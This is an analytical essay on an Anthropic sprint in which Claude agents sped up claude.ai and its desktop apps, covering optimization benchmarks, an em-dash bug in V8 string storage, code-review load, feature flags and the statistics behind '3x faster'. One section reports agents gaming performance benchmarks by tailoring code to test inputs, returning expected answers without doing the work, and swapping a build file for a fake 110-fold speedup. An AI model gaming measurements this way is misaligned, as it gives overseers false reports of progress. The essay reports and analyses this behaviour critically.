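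*PerfAgent* (2026) scores such tasks by dividing the agent's speedup by the human expert's, so a score of 1 means the agent did as well as the expert. The message tree routine became 4.5 times as fast, but it can't be scored this way because no expert optimized the old version by hand. Nobody knows whether a good engineer would have made it three times as fast or ten times as fast.

Liu and colleagues cite researchers who replayed the human reference improvements from GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency on different machines and found that many tasks didn't consistently meet the benchmarks' own validity rules. Timing is therefore a problem for researchers as well as for a team that wants to check 200 changes a day.

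The most recent evidence comes from *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026), which gives each agent a working scientific program and eight hours to make it faster by any method that preserves the results. There is no human solution to match. The agent can run a public test as often as it likes, but a hidden program does the scoring, often on larger inputs that the agent hasn't seen. The score is the share of running time saved, averaged over 32 tasks. A program that runs twice as fast scores 50%, and one that gives wrong results scores zero.

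Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest of the sixteen agents, at 67.4%, and made all 32 programs at least 1.25 times as fast. Claude Opus 5.5, the model closest to the one in the sprint, scored 59.4%. It received zero on three tasks because Anthropic's safety filters stopped the runs, and scored 65.6% on the other 29. The best agent from another company, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 49.2%, and the lowest score was 25.5%. Of the agents' 512 programs, 472 gave correct results, so the agents differed mainly in how much time they saved.

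These programs do heavy numerical work on a processor and have little in common with a chat app, and some of the originals had more room for improvement than others. Still, these results make the sprint's results less surprising. Models of this generation can routinely find large savings in complicated, unfamiliar programs, as long as they can test their edits.

Wang and colleagues go further in the subtitle of their post, writing that "Once Claude can measure something, it can make it faster." Liu and colleagues have some evidence on this from 480 runs by five other agents. Of the runs in which the agent never timed its program, only 11.5% produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast. The figure was 37.1% when the agent timed its program and 44.6% when it also used a profiler, a tool that shows where the time goes. But stronger agents measured more, and agents measured more on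 some tasks than on others. After adjusting for both, the researchers found that timing was associated with a score 4.4 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

So measuring doesn't seem to make an agent much more inventive, but it does let the agent discard its failures, which are common. Liu and colleagues followed a smaller set of runs from one working version to the next, and only 36 of 70 new versions were faster than the one before. An agent working overnight therefore needs a reliable way to tell which versions to keep.

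Results also vary between attempts. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) gave the same agents the same tasks repeatedly. Its figures imply that the speedups from two attempts typically differ by a factor of about 1.8 for one model, OSS-120B, and 4.7 for another, Qwen3.8-27B. Stronger models may be steadier, but where extra attempts are easy to run, it is worth making several and keeping the best. Choosing the best again requires a measurement good enough to distinguish a real speedup from luck.

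### Agents that game the measure

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and coding tool on twelve C programs with deliberate performance faults. The first round produced some implausibly large speedups, up to 492.8-fold. No result that later passed the researchers' checks exceeded 24-fold.

The agents had found shortcuts. In one typical case, the agent didn't change the test, but studied how it exercised the program, worked out what was special about the test's inputs, and rewrote the program to suit them. The rewritten program was extremely fast on the test but not much faster at anything else. In other cases, agents produced the expected answers without doing the work. One swapped a file in the build, which gave an apparent 110-fold speedup that the researchers threw out. The researchers then added explicit rules to the task descriptions. One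 requires a dictionary lookup to return the value the program had stored, instead of guessing it from the pattern of the names.

Cui and colleagues saw this behavior most often with GPT-5.5, and also with Kimi K2.6. None of the seven cases they list involved Claude Opus 4.7, which they also tested. But a single expert reviewed only the suspicious results, so this doesn't show that Claude models never do it.

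The researchers admit that a shortcut can be hard to distinguish from good engineering. If a program will only handle one kind of input, it is sensible to fit it to that input. Making claude.ai especially fast for conversations of ordinary length is a real improvement, because most people have conversations like that, but tuning it to the one sample conversation in the benchmark is worthless.

An agent can drift into optimizing for its benchmarks alone without doing anything that looks like cheating. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month improving a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns, using a public set of benchmarks. The engine ended up heavily overfit, meaning that its speed gains on those benchmarks didn't carry over to other searches. After Luu warned the agent that there was also a holdout, a separate benchmark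 it couldn't see, it began to generalize its optimizations, and the engine's performance on the holdout became acceptable.

In the sprint, the thirteen field measurements served as a holdout. Users open conversations of every length on every sort of computer, so an edit that helps only on the test data will do nothing for them. But those timings come from releases that contain many changes, so they can show that conversations load faster but not which edits are responsible. A useless edit could go undetected if it was released alongside a good one. Only the engineer who approved it was likely to notice, and only by reading the code, because the operation count would have gone down.

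## Faults that Claude traced beyond the planned projects

Some of the delay in claude.ai came from faults that weren't on the engineers' first list of projects and that their thirteen timings could easily miss. Blanco calls these faults invisible bugs and gives two examples: a punctuation mark that froze the page for a second, and half a million hidden page reloads a day.

### An em dash that froze the page

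When Claude answers a programming question, the app shows the code in a separate block with syntax highlighting, which puts keywords in one color and comments in another. Pogorelec reports that highlighting a finished code block could freeze the page for about a second, during which the user couldn't scroll or type.

The freeze happened when a block of code in Claude's reply was finished, a moment that none of the sprint's four user journeys covers. The timing for sending a message stops before then. The freeze could have slowed the loading of an old conversation with code in it, but there it would have looked like any other slow load.

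The freeze happened when the reply contained a character outside Latin-1, a set of 256 characters that covers English and most of what Western European languages need. Em dashes and curly quotation marks are not in the set. A single one anywhere in the reply, even in prose three paragraphs above the code block, made V8 store the entire reply in a different form.

Computers store each character as a number. A byte can hold any number from 0 to 255, which is exactly enough for the Latin-1 character set, so V8 stores a text with one byte per character if all its characters are in Latin-1. The em dash is number 8,212, which needs two bytes. If a text contains even one em dash, V8 stores the whole text in UTF-16, with two bytes for every character.

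| Text | Character numbers | Bytes in memory |
|---|---|---|
| a-b (with a hyphen) | 97, 45, 98 | 97, 45, 98 |
| café | 99, 97, 102, 233 | 99, 97, 102, 233 |
| a—b (with an em dash) | 97, 8212, 98 | 97, 0, 20, 32, 98, 0 |

The dash becomes 20 and 32 because 8,212 is 32 × 256 + 20, and most computers store the low-order byte first. The letters a and b each get a zero that carries no information, but equal widths let V8 find any character immediately. The 10,000th character of a two-byte text starts 19,998 bytes in. If widths varied within a text, V8 would have to count through it from the beginning.

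A long reply of 20,000 characters takes 40 kilobytes of memory instead of 20, which no user would notice. The delay came from how the highlighter processed the text.

### Why wider characters slowed the highlighter

A highlighter recognizes keywords, comments and so on with regexes, which are patterns for matching text. V8 translates each regex into machine code that depends on the width of the characters, so it makes separate versions for one-byte and two-byte text.

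The one-byte version can fetch four characters from memory in one step, twice as many as the two-byte version, and V8 can leave out any part of the pattern that no Latin-1 character could match. The first time a highlighter processes two-byte text, V8 also has to translate all of the highlighter's regexes again, which causes a delay.

V8 treats the two forms separately elsewhere. *How we made JSON stringify more than twice as fast* covers a function that turns a program's data into text. Its main improvements include specialized code for each character encoding and instructions that check several characters at once for symbols that need special treatment. A processor that handles 16 bytes at a time can check 16 narrow characters but only eight wide ones.

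The two-byte path was probably several times slower than the one-byte path for these particular patterns, since Pogorelec writes that returning to one-byte text fixed the problem. Width alone would explain a slowdown of only about a factor of two, so the change would have cut the freeze from one second to half a second, which people would still have noticed.

Highlighting also multiplies small delays. Suppose a highlighter tries 100 patterns at each of 10,000 positions in a block of code, or a million attempts in total. If each attempt takes a tenth of a microsecond, the user waits a tenth of a second and may not notice. At one microsecond each, the page freezes for a second.

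### Finding the dash and getting around it

This fault is hard to trace because a profiler would show the time going into the highlighter's regexes, which are not the cause. An engineer who saw that might rewrite the patterns or switch to another highlighter. Neither change would fix the fault, though a faster highlighter might hide it.

The symptom also seems to come and go. The same block of code can freeze the page in one reply and cause no trouble in another, and it may even behave differently within one conversation. A reply reaches the browser in pieces, and V8 can keep the text in one-byte form until the first piece with a dash arrives, so a code block that ends before then is quick to highlight. If the user reopens the conversation later, the app receives the complete reply, including the dash, and the same block is slow to highlight.

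Comparing two copies of a reply, identical except that one has a hyphen where the other has an em dash, would show within a minute whether punctuation causes the freeze. Suspecting punctuation in the first place is harder. Programmers tend to type hyphens and straight quotation marks in made-up test conversations because those are on the keyboard, so their tests might never show the freeze.

Claude uses many em dashes, and a single one is enough to put a reply on the slow path. If one paragraph in five contained a dash or a curly quotation mark, 89% of ten-paragraph replies would have at least one, so most long answers probably took the slow path. Replies in Russian or Japanese would always have taken it, because nearly every word in those languages uses characters outside Latin-1.

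The fix took about twenty lines. Pogorelec doesn't describe them, but the obvious remedy is to give the highlighter a new one-byte copy of the code, which usually contains only plain characters. The app could convert the code to raw bytes and decode those into a new piece of text, which V8 would then store with one byte per character. Cutting the code out of the reply isn't enough, because V8 saves memory by storing a long excerpt as a reference to the original text, so the excerpt keeps the original's two-byte form.

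This kind of fix would also help the Russian and Japanese users, as long as their code had no comments in their own language. But it would be easy to undo by accident. The lines replace a piece of text with an identical one, so a programmer, or Claude on a later task, might delete them as useless without knowing why they were added. An automatic test could prevent this if its sample reply contained an em dash. The test could probably have detected the difference from the instruction counts that Claude was already using.

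### Half a million hidden reloads

Moving around claude.ai doesn't normally require a reload, which restarts the whole program. A reload may make the user lose a half-written message or their place in a long conversation, and the servers have to send the page's data again.

Blanco reports half a million hidden reloads a day but doesn't give their cause. An app like this one can reload on its own for several reasons. After a new release, a page that was already open may request a file that no longer exists on the server, and many apps then reload to get the new version. Browsers also discard tabs that have been unused for a while to save memory, and reload them when the user returns. If releases caused the reloads, the sprint itself could have made the problem worse while it lasted.

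Despite their number, the hidden reloads caused only modest waiting. If each had taken 3.1 seconds, the 75th percentile for a fresh load before the sprint, users would have lost about 430 hours a day in total, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate that the whole sprint saves tens of thousands of hours a day. The true figure for reloads may be well below 430 hours, because "hidden" could mean that many of them happened in tabs nobody was looking at.

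Timing is a poor way to find such a fault. Each of the thirteen measurements starts when the user does something, so a reload that the app starts by itself doesn't trigger any of them. Even if the launch figures included these reloads, they would have looked like ordinary launches, and making each one faster would not have reduced their number. To notice them, someone has to compare how often the page loads with how often people open it.

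The channel's standing instructions told Claude to check whether the apps' telemetry was accurate and complete, which gave it a reason to make that sort of comparison. An engineer could have done the same, but the work is tedious and might turn up nothing, so an engineer with twenty promising projects would sensibly start with those.

### How much of the diagnosis was Claude's

The em dash case depended most on knowledge of how a browser works internally. A web developer can have a long career without learning that V8 stores text in two widths, because a JavaScript program gives the same results with either and ordinarily can't detect which one V8 has chosen. V8's public source code and articles by its developers explain this, and a language model has probably read much of this material, though few people who build chat apps have.

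Knowing about the two widths isn't enough to connect them to a frozen page. Claude could have reached the same twenty lines in either of two ways. It might have reasoned from the slow regexes to the form of the text, which would be impressive engineering. Or it might have tried many different replies until it saw which ones froze the page, which takes only patience for an agent that can run tests all night.

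The problem in the message tree routine took less inspiration to find. Once Valgrind had identified the dictionary lookups, any good engineer could have found the repeated ones by reading the code. The first clue also came from a person, Attard, who suggested counting instructions.

A person can also give Claude a bad clue. In *A Broken Heart*, Pike describes a dashboard that loaded slowly. After decades of building for the web, Pike was confident that the fault lay in the app's browser code, told Claude that the page surely had React problems, and asked for a list ranked by severity. Claude found plenty, including unnecessary re-renders, and fixed the easiest and most serious ones. The page was hardly any faster, and Pike began to investigate personally.

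Claude's findings seem to have been real faults, but they weren't the reason the page was slow. Cutting re-renders was also one of the planned fixes in Anthropic's sprint, so the same remedy can be worthwhile in one app and almost useless in another. Reading the code can show that a component re-renders too often, but finding out whether that keeps users waiting requires measurement.

Pike's request already contained a diagnosis, and Claude looked for evidence of it. The engineers at Anthropic asked more openly what they had not yet explored. By then Claude had timings from real users to start from and tests to check its answers against. The engineers were also using a newer model than Pike could have used in January 2026. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and one failed attempt on one dashboard is not enough evidence to separate their effects.

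The only faults we know about are those that Claude diagnosed correctly. With so many threads running at once, it must have followed some wrong leads, but nobody has published how many. Even many wrong leads would not have stopped Claude from finding the em dash, because an agent needs only one more test after a wrong guess about the cause, whereas an engineer can lose an afternoon.

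## How more than 3,000 changes were approved and released without a rollback

The em dash fix was one of more than 3,000 changes that Anthropic merged during the sprint. Claude handled each line of work in its own Slack thread, from the first measurement to the release. The engineers approved every change, but with so many threads open they can't have followed every step.

### One thread from start to finish

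A thread could start with a suspicious measurement or an engineer's suggestion. Claude looked for the cause and, if there was no suitable test, built a benchmark that reproduced the problem. It then edited the code, ran the benchmark again and kept the edit if the result improved. According to Pogorelec, Claude also opened the pull requests and watched each deploy.

After a deploy, Claude could see in the timings from users' devices whether the fix had worked. If a release made something slower, Claude had to find the change that caused it. Suppose a release contained about twenty changes. Claude could build the app with only the first ten, test it, and keep halving the set of possible causes. If it had a test that showed the slowdown reliably, it would need at most five builds to find the change.

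Besides setting goals and approving changes, the engineers made the tradeoffs, Wang and colleagues write. A person had to make them because a benchmark measures only one side of a tradeoff. Prefetching makes a click feel faster but puts more load on the servers, and a code cache shortens the desktop app's launch but makes the download bigger. Claude can measure all four quantities, but someone at the company has to decide how many extra requests are worth making to save a tenth of a second.

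### From five threads to 150

Attard asked Claude to explore each kind of count in its own thread and added, "ping me in all of them". An engineer who does the work personally has to prioritize such ideas and may never get to the last one. Starting another thread with Claude took one message, and more than 150 threads were running at the peak.

The sprint's pace came mainly from running many threads at once, so individual threads didn't have to be especially fast. If 150 had run for the whole two weeks, each would have merged about 20 changes, or one every 17 hours. The average number of threads must have been lower than the peak, but even with 50, each would have needed only about four merges a day. A good engineer could probably match that pace if the fixes were small.

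Separate sandboxes keep unfinished edits apart, but finished edits still go into the same master copy. At 3,000 changes in 14 days, one went in every seven minutes on average, day and night. If the automatic checks take twenty minutes, about three other changes have gone in by the time a pull request passes, and nobody has tested it together with them. One thread might rename a function while another adds code that uses the old name. Each change works alone, but together they break the app. Companies with this many merges commonly use a merge queue, which lines up approved changes and tests each one together with those ahead of it.

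The engineers' attention was also limited. If each of 150 threads needed an answer once every two hours, Claude would have sent 75 questions an hour. On a team of ten, each engineer would have had to answer one every eight minutes, on top of approving changes. Nights made this worse because Claude could keep working but couldn't merge anything without a person's approval. If every thread had one change ready by morning, each engineer would have started the day with fifteen to approve.

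### Automatic tests and an automatic reviewer

AI agents have made CI checks much more expensive to run. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, the number of CI jobs (individual automatic runs) at the company grew 25-fold in six months. This is probably partly because an agent can submit an edit, read the error and try again many times before a change is ready, and each attempt may trigger another round of tests.

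Anthropic reduces the load with test impact analysis, which runs only the tests that a change could affect. An edit to the sidebar, for example, doesn't require the billing tests. If the full set of tests took an hour of computing and a typical change affected 5% of them, a day's 214 changes would need about 11 hours instead of 214.

The system can skip a test that would have failed, because two parts of an app can depend on each other through a shared setting or stored data even when neither part's code mentions the other. Such a system is also hard to keep running at this volume. Anthropic patched its test selection service three times before it found a lasting solution.

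Tests find only the kinds of fault they were written to find, so Anthropic also uses Claude as a reviewer. Anthropic found that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past whatever tests and reviews were in place at the time. If each incident had a single cause, the reviewer would have prevented about a third of them.

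The figure doesn't show how often the reviewer objects to code that works. A reviewer that flagged every change would also have caught all the bugs, but it wouldn't have been useful. Unlike a test that runs the code, the reviewer may also share the author's blind spots, because both are Claude. If Claude writes a bug because it misunderstands how V8 behaves, a second copy may well misunderstand it the same way.

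InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) shows how thorough automatic review can be on the team that develops Claude Code, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which is more than most human reviewers or authors would tolerate. The team also found a reviewer spending most of its effort on code that was there before the change. This can turn up old bugs, but it uses time and computing on lines the change doesn't touch.

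### How closely people can have looked

The sprint's 3,000 changes average about 214 a day over two weeks. One person approving them all, working eight hours a day including weekends, would have had just over two minutes for each. Over the ten working days alone, the average is 300 a day. Three engineers wrote the account of the sprint, and others may have approved changes too. The table assumes that each approver spent half of every working day on review.

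| People approving | Changes per person per working day | Time for each change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 8 minutes |
| 30 | 10 | 24 minutes |

A common rule of thumb is that reviewers start to miss faults when they read more than about 400 lines an hour. At that speed, the twenty-line em dash fix takes three minutes to read. Three approvers could not have read every change properly even if all were that short, but ten could have if most were under about fifty lines.

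Understanding why a code change helps is often harder than reading it. The em dash fix, for example, probably looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know how V8 stores text. A reviewer could spend an hour learning that, or could look at Claude's evidence that the page no longer froze and the other tests still passed. Most people with eight minutes available would look at the evidence.

The engineers probably spent more time on some changes than on others. Many of the 3,000 must have been routine, such as adding a timer or deleting a flag. If nine in ten took a minute to approve and the 300 hardest took twenty minutes each, the total would be 145 hours. Ten people could do that in two weeks by each reviewing for about an hour and a half per working day, which is reasonable for a busy team.

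The Claude Code team formally divides review this way. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), it uses several layers of automated checks and AI review, and human approval depends on how risky a change is. Approvers still have to recognize the risky changes, though, and a one-line edit to the code that saves a half-written message could do more harm than a thousand new lines in a test.

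Recognizing them takes some knowledge of how the parts of the app fit together, and that knowledge may be getting rarer. InfoQ reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the code. The same is true of most large programs written by hand, but the person who wrote each part usually understood it at the time. When Claude writes the code, the approver may be the first person to think about it.

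Careful review also gets harder as the proposals get better. If one change in a hundred had a serious fault, someone approving thirty a day would see a bad one about every three days. Staying alert for something that rare is difficult, especially when tests and an automatic reviewer have already passed the change. The number of pull requests engineers rejected or sent back would be better evidence of careful review than the number they approved.

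Still, requiring approval for every change is useful even when the reviews are quick. An engineer who sees all the pull requests can notice that Claude is raising a benchmark's baseline too often, or that two threads are rebuilding the same component in different ways. The requirement also stops Claude from releasing code faster than people can at least glance at it.

### Flags and a first release to employees

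Pogorelec reports that engineers added nearly 200 feature flags for risky changes during the two weeks and removed more than half of them by the end. That is about one flag for every fifteen changes. One flag can cover several changes, but most of the 3,000 probably reached users without one, so the team had to find faults in those changes before merging or fix them quickly afterward.

Flags are particularly useful at this pace because rolling back a release of twenty changes to remove a faulty one would also remove nineteen good ones and any later work that builds on them. Flags also help with the desktop app. A company can't make everyone install an older version at once, but an installed app can check its flags over the internet.

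Flags cause problems if they stay in the code. Each one can be on or off, so ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and no team can test every combination of a hundred. Users may also have to download both the old and the new code, which can make the app slower to load. By the end of the sprint, the team had removed at least about 100 flags but still had several dozen to deal with.

Removing a flag can mean that the new code worked and became permanent, or that the team gave up on the new code and deleted it. So the number of removals doesn't show how many of the risky changes succeeded.

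The riskiest changes went to Anthropic's employees first. Employees make good testers because they use the apps all day and can report faults directly to the people working on them. The more employees there are, the rarer the faults they can find. If 1,000 employees each open the app ten times a day, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them runs into a fault that affects one launch in 10,000 on the first day. For a fault that affects one launch in a million, the chance is only 1%, although a popular app's customers would soon find it.

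Employees are also unlike most customers. They probably have newer computers and faster connections, and more of them write to Claude in English. A fault that appeared only on an old laptop, or only in Japanese, could easily go unnoticed at this stage.

### What two weeks without a rollback can show

Wang and colleagues write that the team merged its changes "without a single customer-facing incident or rollback". Across more than 3,000 changes, that record suggests a low failure rate. If every change had the same independent chance p of causing an incident, the chance of no incidents in 3,000 changes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a failure rate above one in 1,000 is unlikely.

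At that rate, a team that merges ten changes a week could expect an incident about every two years, which would be excellent. At the sprint's pace, the same rate would mean an incident every five days.

| Chance that a change causes an incident | Chance of none in 3,000 changes | Incidents in a year at the sprint's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | less than 0.01% | about 260 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 78 |
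| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | about 26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | about 8 |

Two weeks without a rollback are quite consistent with either of the last two rows, but the difference between 26 incidents a year and eight is large for customers. Anthropic would have to keep up this pace for months to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

The changes weren't really independent, either. Several edits in one thread may depend on the same idea, so they would all fail if it were wrong. If the 3,000 changes amounted to only 150 independent pieces of work, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 2% for each piece.

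The result also depends on what counts as a rollback. The term usually doesn't cover switching off a flag or merging a new change that undoes an old one (which would add to the total of 3,000). In all three cases, customers lose a feature they had just received. The team could have withdrawn a dozen bad changes with flags and still truthfully reported no rollbacks.

With flags available, the team would also have had little reason to roll back a release and lose the good changes in it. The absence of customer-facing incidents is therefore more informative than the absence of rollbacks. It means that no problem became serious for customers, even if the team had to switch something off. But a small bug can annoy many people without anyone declaring an incident. The change failure rate, a common industry measure, is stricter in one respect because it also counts releases that needed an urgent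 repair.

Some faults take longer than two weeks to appear. A program might slowly use up memory, or damage a saved draft that its owner doesn't open for a month. The engineers published their account 27 days after the final measurements, which gave such faults some time to appear.

Some of the changes probably did go wrong at first. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 on load times, the model failed one attempt in forty. Each attempt covered a whole web app, so the rate doesn't apply to small fixes, but 3,000 changes at that rate would include 75 failures. The lack of rollbacks is evidence about Claude together with the tests, the engineers and the flags, so it doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had merged its own work.

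Performance work is also safer than most programming. A faster version of a routine should give the same results as the old one, so Claude can run both on thousands of inputs and compare the results. A new feature has no old version to compare with, and people may disagree about what it should do. The same process would probably work less well for building new features.

### Keeping an app fast when AI writes the code

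The Claude Code team does build new features, and InfoQ says it aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more regressions or production incidents. This is a harder test than the sprint because new features are riskier and the team has to keep this up indefinitely.

OpenAI has the same problem. Martin Spier, who leads work on ChatGPT's performance, writes in *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates* that AI agents have greatly increased the number of code changes, and that shipping so quickly causes slowdowns throughout the system that are hard to see. A change can pass every test and cause no incident but still make the app very slightly slower. If each of 3,000 changes added 0.01% to a waiting time, nobody would notice any one of them, but together they would make the wait 35% longer.

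Some of the slowness that Claude removed in August may have built up in this way. Anthropic's engineers were merging far more code than two years earlier, and more code gives a browser more to download and run. But apps were slow long before AI agents existed, and a single unlucky design choice can cause a fault such as the em dash freeze.

OpenAI's remedy resembles the standing instructions in Anthropic's Slack channel. Spier describes agents that constantly profile the software, detect regressions and look for improvements. If agents keep adding code at the current rate, a company that speeds up its app once and then stops checking will probably lose much of the gain.

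## What "three times faster" measures

"Three times faster" is only one way to sum up the sprint. Wang and colleagues got the figure by combining their thirteen timings. The table gives the 75th percentile of each in milliseconds, from timings collected on users' own devices (real user monitoring).

| Journey | App | August 13 | August 27 | Cut in waiting time | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
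| Launching the app | claude.ai, fresh load | 3,085 | 550 | 82% | 5.6 |
| | Desktop app, cold start | 6,310 | 3,328 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Starting a conversation | Chat, web | 416 | 273 | 34% | 1.5 |
| | Chat, desktop | 460 | 224 | 51% | 2.1 |
| | Claude Code, desktop | 837 | 347 | 59% | 2.4 |
| Loading a conversation | Chat, web | 1,557 | 646 | 59% | 2.4 |
| | Chat, desktop | 1,353 | 488 | 64% | 2.8 |
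| | Claude Cowork, cloud session | 2,566 | 728 | 72% | 3.5 |
| | Claude Code, desktop | 545 | 262 | 52% | 2.1 |
| Sending a message (the app's share) | Chat, web | 180 | 59 | 67% | 3.1 |
| | Chat, desktop | 140 | 64 | 54% | 2.2 |
| | Claude Cowork, cloud session | 928 | 48 | 95% | 19 |
| | Claude Code, desktop | 250 | 52 | 79% | 4.8 |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. *How Anthropic Made Claude.ai 3x Faster in 14 Days* (Qureshi, 2026) calls the first result "an 82% speed improvement", but the 82% is the drop in load time, which made the page 5.6 times as fast. If its speed had risen by 82%, the page would have taken 1.7 seconds to load.

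### Why the average is a geometric mean

The headline figure is the geometric mean of the thirteen ratios in the last column. Their product is about 2.4 million, and the thirteenth root of that is 3.1.

An ordinary average of ratios can give contradictory answers. Suppose one action speeds up from 100 milliseconds to 25 and another slows down from 100 to 400. The first is now four times as fast and the second a quarter as fast, so the average speedup is about 2.1, and the app seems twice as fast. But the first action takes a quarter as long as before and the second four times as long, which also averages about 2.1, so the app seems to take twice as long. The geometric mean is 1 either way, because the two changes cancel out.

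The same thing happens with the sprint's results. The ordinary average of the thirteen speedups is 4.1. Averaging the share of the old waiting time that remains gives 37%, which corresponds to a speedup of 2.7. The geometric mean falls between the two and gives the same speedup whether the ratios are old time over new or new over old.

The average gives equal weight to equal relative improvements, however short the wait. Halving any one of the thirteen new times would raise it from 3.1 to about 3.3. Cutting a Cowork message from 48 milliseconds to 24 would therefore count as much as cutting the desktop app's cold start from 3.3 seconds to 1.7, though users would notice only the faster cold start. The cold start has the second-lowest ratio in the table, but its improvement saved the most time, almost three seconds.

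### Other ways to sum up the table

| Summary | Times as fast |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all thirteen ratios | 3.1 |
| Geometric mean with equal weight for each of the four journeys | 3.0 |
| Geometric mean without Cowork messages | 2.7 |
| All thirteen times added together | 2.6 |
| Geometric mean without any of the four message timings | 2.5 |
| Median ratio | 2.4 |

Only five of the thirteen measurements improved threefold or more. The nineteenfold improvement for Cowork messages raises the average a good deal, and it is that large mainly because Cowork was so slow before. On August 13, sending a message took 928 milliseconds in Cowork and between 140 and 250 in the other three products. Two weeks later, all four took between 48 and 64. If Cowork had started at 250, like Claude Code, the overall average improvement would have been 2.8 times.

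Adding up the times has the opposite weakness, because the longest wait dominates the total. The desktop app's cold start makes up a third of the total on August 13 and almost half on August 27.

None of these summaries is weighted by how often people do each thing. Someone who opens claude.ai once, returns to an old conversation and sends ten messages would have waited a total of about 6.4 seconds before the sprint and 1.8 after it, a speedup of 3.6 times. Someone who starts the desktop app, begins two chats and sends twenty messages would have gone from 10 seconds to 5.1, a speedup of 2 times. Adding 75th percentiles like this isn't strictly correct, since few people get a slow wait every time, but the two users clearly got different speedups.

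"About 3x" is therefore defensible, but near the top of the reasonable range. "Two and a half to three times" would describe the whole table better, and people who mainly chat in the desktop app got closer to a twofold speedup.

### Waits that the thirteen timings don't cover

The message timings leave out the time the model spends writing. If a full reply takes ten seconds, the 121 milliseconds saved on the web shorten the wait by only about 1%. Switching from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would save more than two seconds.

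The small saving may still matter. By a common rule of thumb, people perceive a response as immediate if it comes within about a tenth of a second. All four message timings were above that limit before the sprint and are now below it. Users still wait about as long for the answer, but they no longer wonder whether the app registered the Enter key.

A 75th percentile is also a poor measure of the worst cases. The slowest fifth of page loads could have stayed as slow as before, and the figure for claude.ai would still have fallen to 550 milliseconds. This group probably includes very long conversations, where the app has more data to fetch and more messages to draw, as well as page loads on old laptops and poor connections. The people with the slowest page loads may have gained more than the table suggests, or hardly anything. The 95th percentile, the time that only one case in twenty exceeds,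 would give a better idea of which.

The four journeys cover 95% of activity, which leaves out actions such as searching old conversations or changing settings. The sprint also covered only the website and the desktop app. More people use Claude on their phones, according to estimates by the market research company Similarweb. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) gives 157 million monthly users for the mobile apps in August 2026, compared with 111 million visitors to the website.

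### Checking the hours saved

Wang and colleagues estimate that the faster apps save users tens of thousands of hours of waiting a day, while Qureshi writes "thousands". Tens of thousands of hours means at least 20,000 hours, or 72 million seconds. A fresh load of claude.ai became about 2.5 seconds faster, so it would take 28 million fresh loads a day to save that much.

This looks possible given Similarweb's estimate that claude.ai had 950 million visits in August, or about 31 million a day. If every visit began with a fresh load, faster launches alone would save about 21,500 hours.

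Some visits don't begin that way, because a person may come back to a tab that is still open. But visitors also do more than load the site. Rijo reports an average of 4.26 pages per visit. The table below is based on guesses that half of the pages after the first were old conversations and that people sent five messages per visit.

| Action on the web | Times a day | Saving each time | Hours saved a day |
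|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh load | 31 million | 2.5 seconds | 21,500 |
| Opening an old conversation | 50 million | 0.9 seconds | 12,700 |
| Sending a message | 150 million | 0.12 seconds | 5,000 |

The total is about 39,000 hours, excluding the desktop app. But these savings are differences between 75th percentiles, and the average saving is probably smaller, since most loads took less than three seconds. If the average were half as large, the total would be about 20,000 hours. Both totals fit Anthropic's estimate of "tens of thousands", though the true figure is probably toward the lower end of that range.

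The estimated 20,000 hours saved per day comes to about 20 seconds a month for each of the site's 111 million monthly visitors. The average visit lasts six minutes, so people spend around three million hours a day on the site, and the sprint saved them less than 1% of that. Adding up the savings also counts half a second for each of a million people the same as 139 hours for one person. Nobody can use half a second for anything else, so the benefit is more that the app feels less irritating, which is hard to measure in hours.

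### Other explanations for the improvement

The table compares the apps on two dates, and more than the code could have changed between them. Some people return from vacation and some students go back to school in late August, so the mix of computers and countries may have shifted. Browsers update automatically. Most of the timings also include some time on the server, and servers respond faster when fewer people are using them.

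The two dates are at least well chosen, since both were Thursdays. Traffic also seems to have been steady. According to Similarweb, monthly visits stayed between 947 and 969 million from May on, and the 2% drop in August was far too small to reduce server load much.

A change in the mix of users could hardly have produced the largest results. On August 27, three-quarters of fresh loads took 550 milliseconds or less. If the app had not changed, those loads would have had to come from people whose computers and connections were already that fast. If those people made up a fifth of the traffic on August 13, their share would have had to almost quadruple in two weeks. Faster computers would also have sped up everything by roughly similar factors, but the actual factors range from 1.5 to 19.

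Outside causes matter more for the small results. If they had made everything 10% faster, the true speedup for starting a chat on the web would be 1.4 times instead of 1.5, and the overall average would be 2.8 times.

The baseline may also have been unusually slow. Companies tend to start work on speed when users complain, which is more likely after a few bad weeks. Some of the slowness might have gone away with ordinary repairs. A chart of the daily figures from June to September would show whether August 13 was typical and whether the times fell in steps that match particular releases.

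I would worry more about the instrumentation than about the users. If someone changes the code that decides when a page counts as ready, the recorded time can fall while users wait just as long. During the sprint, Claude was responsible for both the apps and their telemetry, and a change that draws the screen in a different order can make the timer stop earlier by accident. There is no sign that this happened, and it could hardly have happened in all thirteen places at once, but a nineteenfold gain deserves a second look. A simple check would be to film the screen while someone uses the August 13 and August 27 versions on the same laptop.

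The measurements can also understate the improvement, because they leave out users who close the tab before the page is ready. When the site gets faster, more people with slow connections wait for the page to load, which adds their slow load times to the figures.

### What feature flags could add

The team's feature flags could have removed most of these doubts. A company can turn a flag on for a random half of its users and leave it off for the rest. Both groups use the app on the same day, with the same mix of computers and the same server load, so any lasting difference between them comes from the new code.

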